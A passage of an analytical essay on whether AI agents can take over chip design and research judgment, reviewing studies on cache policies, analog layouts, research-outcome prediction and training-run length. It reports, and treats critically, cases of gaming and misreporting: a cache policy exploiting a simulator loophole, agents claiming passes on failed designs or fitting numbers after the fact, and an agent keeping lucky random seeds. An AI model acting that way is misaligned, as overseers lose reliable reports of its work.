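Several groups have given agents larger parts of the design process. Ding, Zou and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles set the most complete goals, in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026). Their 11 tasks included ranking search results and removing duplicate boxes from an object detector's output. For the tasks that started from a specification, an agent received a correct but slow C++ program, one test input, a fixed interface and a limit on hardware resources. It had up to five rounds of an hour each to produce a fast circuit, whose output was checked with hidden tests.

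The designs were for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. Ding and colleagues calculated each design's speed from a simulation and the timing of its finished layout.

The experiments compared agents writing RTL code directly with agents writing C++ that a compiler turns into RTL. Designs made through the compiler were on average 2.3 times as fast as direct RTL, and 2.6 times as fast once an agent had also edited the compiler's output. The second average covers 13 results from eight of the tasks. Those results range from slightly slower than direct RTL to almost 14 times faster, and each experiment ran only once.

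In the duplicate-box task, one agent added two short instructions to its C++ code, and the compiler built a circuit that handles 256 boxes at once. When the same agent wrote RTL directly, it wrote far more code and got a circuit that compares 32 boxes at once and suppresses 8. On six tasks where every combination worked, the weaker of the two models tested achieved 40% of the stronger model's speedup when writing RTL directly and 95% when using the compiler. Ding and colleagues attribute the compiler's advantage to design knowledge that people had built into it.

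Choosing how many operations a circuit performs at once is partly an architectural decision, and chip companies mostly left architecture to people. The agents could make this choice because a correct program defined the right answer for every input and the circuit's speed could be measured. This fits the formal-goal explanation, but nobody in the study had to decide what the circuit was for.

Work on processor caches went further into architecture. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When it is full, a replacement policy determines which copy to discard. Engineers have competed for years to design better policies, and the winning margins are usually 1% to 3%.

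*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to design cache policies. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the versions that score well. Two days of searching produced policies tuned to traces from Google's data centers that improved processor speed by 5.3% over the best earlier policy. On an older, heavily studied set of programs, 18 days of searching gave a 0.9% improvement. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people took three to five times as long to develop the earlier policies. The smaller gain is probably the fairer comparison with human skill, because designers of cache policies had hardly explored the programs that gave the larger one.

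Before the search began, people chose the problem, the measure of speed and the programs to run, and limited the policy's own records to 48 kilobytes. They also supplied the simulator, research literature and the code of the best earlier policy as a starting point. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that the work still involved a lot of human guidance, with people doing the higher-level thinking and the model doing most of the detailed development.

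The simulator also contained a loophole. It did not support policies that send writes past the cache, and compiling the program for speed removed the check against them. One generated policy skipped the cache for some writes, and the simulator lost the data. The processor then appeared to run 3% to 4% faster than with the best earlier policy because it was skipping some of its work. The score did not reveal the fault because the simulator replayed recorded memory accesses and never checked whether a computation gave the right answer.

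A human engineer would know that a cache must not lose data, even if nobody had written it down. The goal had seemed formal because competitors in earlier contests shared such assumptions. Gupta and colleagues also had to check by hand that the winning policies could work in real hardware, a step they describe as still "human intensive".

Part of that check soon became automatic. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) required every candidate to include a calculation of how much storage it used, and the system rejected any that exceeded the limit. People still checked the final calculation by hand. The task this time was prefetching at three levels of cache. Prefetching means guessing what data the processor will need and fetching it early.

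The search took about two months and produced a design 0.3% faster than the hand-designed winner of a 2026 contest. One part of the search tried more than 12,000 candidates, about half of which contributed nothing. The original system had made little progress on the three levels together, so the researchers divided the problem and decided which level to improve first. They say the final design combines known ideas and has "limited novelty".

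### From a description to a layout

Agents can also carry a design through several stages in a row. In *ASIC-Agent*, Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025) built a system in which a main agent writes RTL from a plain-language description. Other agents test the code, run the layout software and fit the result into a ready-made chip frame. The system had access to open-source design tools, the tools' documentation and a database of known errors and fixes. Allam and colleagues report that it completed a broad range of tasks when it used the language model Claude 4 Sonnet.

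The tasks were open-ended, so a fixed test was not enough. Instead, a second language model graded the work against checkpoints. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tests included random inputs. The researchers avoided checkpoints that require an opinion, such as "the code is well structured", and human reviewers adjusted the grader until its scores matched their expectations. People wrote the standard that the AI system applied, and they decided when its grading was good enough.

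*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) is the most ambitious of these studies. "Tapeout" is the release of a finished design to the factory, and the title borrows from "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to a language model and use the code without reading it closely. Yoshioka had agents design an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Analog design is known as a craft because small details of the layout can ruin a circuit that looks correct on paper.

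Yoshioka supplied numerical targets for speed, accuracy, power and area, and agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs that generated the circuit and its layout. A separate supervising agent recalculated their results and sent three standard review requests. All the design agents received the same layout advice, and their area targets were calculated in the same way. One agent had a reference package from an earlier design by Yoshioka's group, which included the architecture, relative component sizes and pictures of the layout. Another had only the specification, and a third had to model every block in software before designing circuits.

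| | With a reference design | Specification only | Models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help | None | Human advice four times, and a stronger AI agent | A stronger AI agent |
| Signal quality after layout (60 decibels required) | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Area in square micrometers | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
| Hours to pass the final checks | 18.9 | Not reached | 26.8 |

All three agents met the accuracy target before layout, so the reference design helped mainly with arranging the components. Chip designers have long reused old blocks, but an AI system that adapts an old design to a new factory process can reuse more of the judgment in it, because the old block doesn't have to fit unchanged.

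The agents sometimes reported a pass when the design had failed. One agent measured a signal quality of 67 decibels instead of the correct 57.7 because its software had treated the electrical coupling between neighboring wires as coupling to ground. A logic block passed the automatic comparison with its circuit diagram although some connections were missing. Near the deadline, a helper agent reached the target by interpreting the converter's output with numbers it had chosen after seeing the result. This would not work on a real chip without calibration, and the supervising agent rejected it and scored the design the same way as the others.

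Another AI system can therefore do much of the checking, if it works independently and someone has decided what it should check. But the most serious problems in Yoshioka's study all occurred in designs that had passed the standard layout checks. He expects the designer's job to shift from making circuits to checking whether results can be trusted. The agents also kept improving a design after it met the specification, until the deadline.

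Yoshioka writes that the agent with the reference design reached "signoff without human intervention". "Signoff" here means that the design passed its checks in simulation, not that anyone approved the cost of making the chip, and nobody made one. The simulations left out noise and the small random differences between components. An error would only have wasted some computing time, so the study belongs in the column of the table where the two explanations agree.

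Yoshioka also tested two freely available models on a commercial factory process, whose details he could not legally send to an outside AI company. The better one passed five of six tasks. Neither could repair a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms. The repaired circuit either works or does not, so the failure shows that a task with a clear standard can still be too hard for a model.

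### What "best" means

In all of these studies, people chose the goal. Markov argues in Tom's Hardware that skipping this step does not work. If someone asks a model to design the best chip for AI without defining "best" unambiguously, he says, the model could produce anything, and the person then has to play "whack-a-mole", correcting one unwanted feature after another.

A human architect would face the same ambiguity. A good one would ask what programs the customers run, what they pay for electricity and when the chip has to be ready, and a general AI system can ask these questions too. Better research could answer some of them, but others depend on a choice. For example, whether to sell a cheap chip to many buyers or an expensive one to a few depends partly on how much risk the company's owners want to take. An AI system can recommend an answer, but it becomes the goal only when someone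 with the authority to set the goal adopts it.

Markov's objection therefore covers two separate problems. More capable AI systems may overcome missing information, but when a decision is missing, the question is who owns it, and greater capability does not settle that.

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam of NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison thinks choosing the problem will become the scarce skill. Writing for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, he describes testing a system called the Gauntlet on problems from 85 recent architecture papers. It proposed a workable mechanism in 95% of 475 runs, each within 20 minutes. In about half of the cases it found the paper's solution, and in most of the others it found a valid alternative. He concludes that architects now have enough ideas but lack ways to evaluate them.

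He reported these figures for his own system, and "workable" is a much weaker result than a chip that performs well. The problems also came from published papers, so a researcher had already found each one and thought it worth solving, and reviewers had agreed. If the figures hold up, AI systems can do much of the creative work in architecture after someone has chosen the question.

Ghose and colleagues also think that the main obstacles lie outside the models. They list six things that are still missing for an automated engineer who develops chip-design tools:

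- cheap measurements that reliably predict the results of expensive ones
- scoring rules that put hard requirements, such as correct behavior, ahead of improvements in speed or power
- ways to verify changes to the tools' own code
- a memory of hypotheses and failed experiments that lasts for months and records the evidence for each claim
- coordination among agents that work on layouts, algorithms, code and tool settings
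- direct access to the state of a design, which agents now have to piece together from logs and reports

The first three items are about how to tell whether a result is good. Ghose and colleagues warn that without better scoring rules, agents may relax a constraint or make something worse that nobody measures, much as the cache policy did. They add that tasks whose goals are hard to specify or audit remain open. All six items are problems that engineers could solve, as one would expect if the formal-goal explanation were complete. But the list covers what an automated engineer needs in order to work and leaves out who would approve its results.

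### What the 2026 verification survey adds

Results from commercial projects are less encouraging than the demonstrations. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveyed 604 engineers with the Wilson Research Group, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. The company's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

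In Harry Foster's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, compared with 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the chip can go into production without a respin.

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants already used AI beyond pilot projects, most often to find the causes of faults, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests covered. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across verification. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or explaining the results.

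The survey does not show that AI tools are making chips worse, or even that they don't help. Foster says it does not establish a cause for the fall in first-time success. Its definition of AI also included older machine learning and optimization methods, so the 82.8% does not measure how many engineers use general AI systems.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that more participants than before worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex designs. Part of the fall may therefore come from harder projects in the sample. If all 320 respondents working on custom chips answered the question, the 5% is 16 people.

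Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* (2024) called that year's 14% the lowest rate in two decades. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024. It also reports that unusually many participants skipped certain questions in 2024. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 surveys is more reliable because they used the same recruitment method, but the comparison still has to account for the change in projects.

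The survey's account of how chips fail is more useful. According to Siemens EDA, a finished product may fail because of how its hardware, software and power management interact, even if every block is correct and every planned test passes. Sometimes nobody has specified how the parts should behave together, and engineers only find out when they switch on the first chip. The written tests are then only part of the standard, so verification is partly a judgment stage. The unwritten part is probably larger in a big commercial chip than in a small circuit with one designer.

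### Which explanation the evidence favors

The formal-goal explanation accounts well for who does the work. Where people supplied a score, agents chose how much of a circuit should run in parallel, invented cache policies and diagnosed faults in analog layouts. Chip companies had left some of these tasks to people for decades. General AI systems have also weakened the original restriction to formal goals, because they can turn some informal descriptions into formal ones and can follow an expert's advice given in words. Even in chip design, it is no longer safe to assume that software cannot do the judgment stages.

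The same studies provide almost no evidence about ownership, because mistakes in them had such minor consequences. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has used layouts from its AlphaChip system in three generations of its AI processors, and that Synopsys, a supplier of design software, says more than 100 production chips have been designed with its AI optimization tool. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that high stakes don't stop a company from delegating work when it can measure the result. They do not show that anyone has delegated the choice of goal or the final approval.

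Small academic designs are good evidence that AI systems can do a task, but they don't establish how much of a whole chip those systems could take over. Yoshioka's best converter covers 0.036 square millimeters, and one person could write down nearly everything it had to do. A large chip has many such blocks, managed by different teams, and the survey suggests that many of the hardest faults arise where the blocks meet.

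Published results also reflect a selection effect. Researchers need a number to show that their system works, so they choose problems that already have a score or construct a score themselves. An AI system that picked the right product for a company would be hard to evaluate in a conference paper. The absence of such results is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems can't pick the right product, and even a long series of successes on scored problems does little to show that they can.

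Better evidence would have to come from expensive projects. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, surveyed more than 40 systems and said that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial chip to manufacture without human involvement. Their scale of automation runs from drawing layouts by hand to fully autonomous design, and even at the top level a person defines what the chip is for. Zang and colleagues chose to define autonomy this way, so their scale is not evidence that machines cannot set the goal.

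## Whether AI systems can make the judgments in AI research

AI researchers also have to choose goals, and they make many smaller judgments on the way to each one. They use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and automation did reach coding first. The third premise of the argument from chips is that people will keep doing the slow stages. Whether that holds now depends largely on whether AI systems can acquire research taste too.

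### Four acts of judgment

Research taste covers at least four acts. Suppose an AI company finds that its model makes mistakes when answering questions about very long documents.

- **Setting priorities.** Someone decides whether this problem deserves people and computing power, or whether the company should work on coding instead.
- **Choosing an approach.** The team could change the training data, redesign the part of the network that looks back over earlier text, or give the model a search tool.
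- **Choosing the next experiment.** New training data helps with contracts but makes answers about novels worse, and someone has to pick what to try that afternoon.
- **Deciding what a result shows.** A later version scores two points higher. Someone has to work out whether the method or luck produced the gain, and whether it will survive in a much larger model.

Researchers usually discover a bad choice of experiment within hours or days, and a bad approach within weeks. They may never discover a bad priority, because nobody sees what the company would have found by working on something else. For the same reason, there is far more evidence about how well AI systems make the smaller choices than the larger ones.

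### Choosing an approach

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of approach by asking which of two competing methods had done better on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in a paper. They took the pairs from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. One pair consisted of two ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea newer than June 1, 2024, when the training data of the model they used, GPT-4.1, ends. The model could search for and read related papers, but only those from before that date.

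Without special training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 language-processing researchers, and five people with relevant experience judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs. Using only the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have raised that to 27. The trained system was right on 29. It was also scored more strictly, because it saw each pair in both orders and had to answer correctly both times.

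Forty-five pairs is a small sample, though. The system got two more pairs right than the best researchers, and its true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on a typical prediction, whereas someone choosing an approach for a real project would read for longer and probably try a small version first.

A system can also do well on such a test by using shortcuts. Papers usually report that a new method beats older ones, so a system that just recognized the newer idea would often be right. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy depended little on whether the newer idea had won. They also used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. For example, the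 system seemed to somewhat overrate complex and specialized ideas.

The most realistic trial used unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 such ideas, about half of them from an AI system, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues' system correctly predicted how the new idea would compare with a standard method in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but weak.

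*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 77.1%, for a small model that anyone can download, after training it on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. GPT-5, a much more capable model in general, scored 61.1% without that training. This part of research taste may therefore depend less on general ability than on having seen many past outcomes.

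Mule and colleagues' main result is a weaker test of foresight than Wen and colleagues' because the test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas. Leaderboards also compare methods from different papers, and one team may have tuned its method more carefully than another. However, Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to results from 2024 and later in other fields.

Both studies test whether a system can pick the better of two given approaches. Coming up with a good approach is harder, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a trial in which AI agents had to do so. The company gave agents based on its model Claude an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scale used, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance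 when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, which is a reason not to read the result as a comparison of talent. But a company would also give agents many more hours, because their hours are cheap.

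The third premise already looks doubtful for choosing an approach when a trusted score can rank the candidates. It is harder to doubt the premise for ideas that change what everyone else tries afterwards.

### Low apples and high apples

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of the difference. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as they can, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. One of those records came from Muon, a new training algorithm that human researchers developed for the contest. It reduced the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and several companies later used it in much larger models.

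AI systems helped with four recent records. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes two of them. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2% of the time, and the other merged two operations and saved about 0.9%. Comparing these savings with Muon's is a little unfair, because much less time was left to save by the time AI systems were used. But other tests of agents that optimize code have also found many surface-level speedups and few new algorithms.

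Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, offer a simple model of this. They treat the possible improvements to a method as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but reach only the low apples, which make up a share λ of the total. Apples get harder to find as they run out, so each dollar removes a constant fraction of those that remain within reach. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which that money finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

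λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The part that begins with λ counts the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The other part counts the high apples and doesn't include spending on agents.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them eight times as fast per dollar as people do (r_A = 4 and r_H = 0.5). The table gives the share of apples left on the tree.

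| Units of money spent | All on agents | All on people | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 14% |

The agents get far ahead at first but stall at 40%, and the people overtake them before the second unit of spending is used up. That second unit gains the agents only about one percentage point, so running more of them adds little. One agent may therefore be worth a week of an expert's work, but doubling the agents does not double the amount of expert work they can replace.

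The best mix spends money on agents until the next dollar would pick as many apples if it went to people. Setting the two returns equal gives the amount to spend on agents:

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

With the numbers above, this is about 0.59 units. Spending on people cancels out of the calculation, so the answer stays at 0.59 however large the budget is, and the rest of the budget goes to people.

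A dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples after the agents' turn as before it. Each new generation of agents therefore produces one jump in progress, after which progress returns to its old rate. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a faster tool saves time on every later project. If Cunningham and Shetty are right, agents could take over a large share of a company's tasks without a lasting rise in its rate of progress, as long as the agents' reach stayed the same.

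But their reach can grow. In a second version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI research itself, and picking them makes the next generation of agents taller. When the agents' reach rises a little, the number of new apples they can pick depends on f, the density of apples at that height, and each apple adds β to the next generation's reach. Progress sustains itself without human help if f × β is above 1. If it is 0.5, an extra 10 centimeters of reach leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total gain never exceeds 20. If it is 1.5, the same 10 centimeters leads to 15, then 22.5, and the gains keep growing. The condition resembles the one for Yudkowsky's reactor. Cunningham and Shetty do not estimate f or β, and they call this version a proof of concept.

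The model counts an apple as low if an agent can pick it, so every success by an agent is a low apple by definition. The same problem came up with chip design, where any automated stage could be called "formal all along". To make a prediction, someone would have to mark the high apples before the agents try. The model also leaves out the help that AI systems give to people, and it assumes that a human discovery never exposes new low apples. A new training algorithm surely exposes some, since it comes with settings that nobody has tuned yet.

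Impressive speedup figures need careful interpretation. Anthropic routinely asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. On code that people have already polished, Cunningham and Shetty put AI agents' contribution in March 2026 at about a week of skilled work in one passage and around a month in another, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

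So people may keep a narrower part of the second act than the third premise suggests, only the approaches that nobody could have reached through small improvements. Nobody knows how long they will keep it, because each generation of agents has reached further than the last.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better.

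There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% were typical of the two kinds of moments, the model would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at more than two thirds of all moments. The 20% probably understates the models' ability, though, because a model that proposes the same good step as the researcher isn't counted as doing better.

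The weak moments were identified in hindsight, and during a session nobody knows whether the current moment is one of them. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would give up many good decisions of their own, and following it only at the right times would require the judgment that the advice is supposed to replace. The judge was also a Claude model and may favor the reasoning of other Claude models. The second set of moments only partly rules out this bias.

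The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably the most informative result, because it compares models on the same moments. A wrong choice also wastes little. If a bad experiment takes an hour of computing, a company can let agents try several next steps at once and keep whichever helps, even when their individual choices are worse than a researcher's. The third premise is therefore weak for choosing experiments, despite the 20%. People will probably keep choosing experiments themselves mainly when a single experiment is very expensive.

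### Deciding what a result shows

AI systems interpret results well when a quick check can confirm the interpretation. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, but there is little doubt about the diagnosis, because engineers could check whether the jobs still crashed.

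AI systems are still uneven even at diagnosis. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to solve. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

Results that can't be checked quickly are harder to judge. Cunningham and Shetty describe a small example from March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together shortened training by around 11%. Karpathy said the adjustments were real, and most of them were changes to constants and similar details. But the changes that "worked" also included new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run. A lucky seed improves one run without improving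 the method. An agent that follows the score has no reason to discount such a gain, though an experienced researcher normally would.

Whole projects require this kind of judgment at the end. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. That was a real achievement, although workshops accept papers more readily than the conferences that host them.

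People still did some of the judging. Wen and colleagues describe how researchers chose a workshop paper from an earlier version of the group's system. The system produced 256 candidate papers, and the researchers picked three by hand because language models could not reliably judge which were best. The workshop accepted one of the three. Nobody knows how many of the other 253 it would have accepted.

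The agents in the safety project scored 97%, so they had nearly solved the problem by the measure that people had written. But that score did not establish whether the method would also work on large commercial models.

The third premise therefore holds up better for interpretation than for the choice of approach or experiment. Anthropic also lists "which results to trust" among the judgments where people still have an advantage. The premise is weakest for faults that a rerun can confirm. Agents may also come to handle the harder cases as they learn to repeat an experiment with several seeds or at several sizes, since these are routine precautions that someone can write down. But repeating an experiment at full size can cost as much as a commercial training run, so some decisions about what a small model's result means for a large one will still have to be made without that test.

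### Setting priorities

No test like the ones above measures how well AI systems choose what to work on. The closest evidence comes from AI companies' accounts of their own work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works on clearly specified tasks that people assign, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition leaves out setting priorities. OpenAI says people still do that and also judge which ideas and results to pursue.

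The agents need a fair amount of human help. Their success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes tasks that failed despite help, and an intervention could be anything from a one-word correction to a rescue. Another AI system decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which were probably among the tasks that required the most judgment.

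OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The list has a separate category for high-level planning, which covers decisions about what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. This category made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision to cancel a year of work would count for less than the thousands of lines an agent may write to carry out a minor request.

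Anthropic's 26% figure also needs careful reading. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rated its work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work at the second-highest level, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development was at these two levels in August 2026. Anthropic found no work at the top level, the only one where an AI system would find the problem itself, decide what to do about it, and develop and deploy the solution without a person.

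The word "leads" is slightly misleading, because a person still supplies the prompt, which contains the priority. The share could in principle rise from 26% to 100% without Claude choosing any research direction.

Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Nobody outside the company has repeated the ratings. The records also probably cover tasks better than the conversations in which someone decided that a task was worth doing.

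In response to those who think that priorities matter most, Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now good at that work. If so, people can spend most of their time setting direction while agents do the rest, and research speeds up even if Claude never develops good taste.

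In Cunningham and Shetty's model, however, incremental work uses up the easy improvements, and progress may then have to wait for a breakthrough after all. Whether incremental work is enough depends on how many easy improvements remain and how quickly each generation of agents becomes able to make harder ones. Anthropic also expects that taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which AI systems failed at for a while and then learned.

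That could happen, but it would be hard for models to learn to set priorities the way they learned to choose approaches. Wen and colleagues had 6,000 pairs of methods with known results. No comparable record exists for priorities, because companies rarely publish the projects they turned down and nobody knows how those projects would have gone. Meanwhile, the number of decisions is growing. Anthropic says its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

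The third premise therefore holds for priority-setting for now, more because good tests are missing than because AI systems have failed them. People might also keep making these decisions after AI systems become good at them, since someone has to be accountable for how a company spends its money.

A drop in human corrections would not be enough to show that AI systems had taken over setting research priorities. Busy managers may approve an AI system's project list without much thought, or the system may learn to propose whatever the managers already like. A more convincing test would be for a company to have an AI system and its research leaders rank the same proposals separately, and to record both rankings before work began. Where the rankings differed, the company would fund some projects from each list and later have people who did not know who had chosen which project judge the results.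 If the AI system's choices did as well or better over several rounds, and the company then let it assign people and computing power without approving each project, priority-setting would be automated in the ordinary sense.

Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as a good result, as with a chip's specification. The contest would also be slow. A company may choose only a handful of major research directions a year, so collecting 45 comparisons, as many as Wen and colleagues gave their experts, would take years.

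## Waiting times that faster thinking does not shorten

An AI company whose systems could make every judgment in AI research would still have to wait for experiments to finish and models to train. Fixed latency is waiting time that more or faster thinking does not shorten. Chip manufacture is the clearest example. Once a design has gone to the factory, the first chips come back on the same day regardless of how much thinking the engineers do in the meantime.

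### Three kinds of delay

One physical delay is chip manufacturing, which the ITRS put at weeks. A respin means waiting for the factory again, as most of the custom-chip projects in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey presumably did. Better design software can make a respin less likely, but it doesn't speed up manufacturing.

A computing delay is the time machines take to run a program. The simulations Jed Harris remembered from Intel caused such delays, and so do training runs. Thinking harder during a run does not speed it up, but a better training method, found beforehand, reduces the arithmetic the machines have to do.

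Some experiments have to be run in sequence. A researcher who needs Monday's result to choose Tuesday's experiment can't run both on Monday, even with a thousand assistants. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments but not the time each experiment takes to run.

A training run takes computing time, and its steps must happen in order. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, starting from the values the previous step produced. Many chips can share the arithmetic within one step, but none can begin step 1,000 before step 999 has finished.

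| What changes | Making a chip | A training run | A chain of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| More researchers | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Faster thinking | No effect | No effect | Shorter gaps between experiments |
| More computers | No effect | Shorter, up to a point | Shorter experiments, up to a point |
| Better software | No effect | Shorter | Shorter experiments |

Only the first column is fixed in every row. Safety pauses also take time, but the company that orders them decides how long they last.

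### How long a training run takes

Chan and colleagues cite *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* for the figure of three months or more that they gave in September 2026. Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI published it in July 2025. It covers 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by the computing power used in training. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

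Emberson and Edelman expected training runs to stop getting longer because a company that starts training today commits itself to today's methods, and mostly to today's chips. If it waits, it can start with better methods and chips. Beyond a certain run length, starting later and training for less time produces a better model.

A short calculation gives their limit. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and that algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start that long before the deadline, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The useful training that the company gets is then proportional to

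L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Emberson and Edelman estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability by a factor of 3 each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.40. The longest worthwhile run is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or about 8.6 months.

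If the trend since 2020 continued, training runs would reach that length in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so training runs may already have stopped getting longer.

### A research cycle in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, an AI company spends 90 days on research and then 90 days training a new model with the results. How much time faster thinking saves depends heavily on the kind of delay.

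| | Research | Training | Whole cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | |
| Research ten times faster | 9 days | 90 days | 99 days | 1.8 times |
| Better algorithms also halve the run | 9 days | 45 days | 54 days | 3.3 times |

The second row is Amdahl's law again. Even instant research would only double the company's speed as long as training takes 90 days. The research in this example is about training, so its results can shorten the training run and raise that limit. If the second half of the cycle were chip manufacture instead, the limit would stay at double.

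The example assumes that research stops while the model trains. In practice it continues, and a company with enough computers could start a new run every 90 days even before research sped up. Making research ten times faster would then not bring the next run forward, but ten times as much research would go into each run, so the models might improve much more from one run to the next.

### Whether companies would shorten their runs

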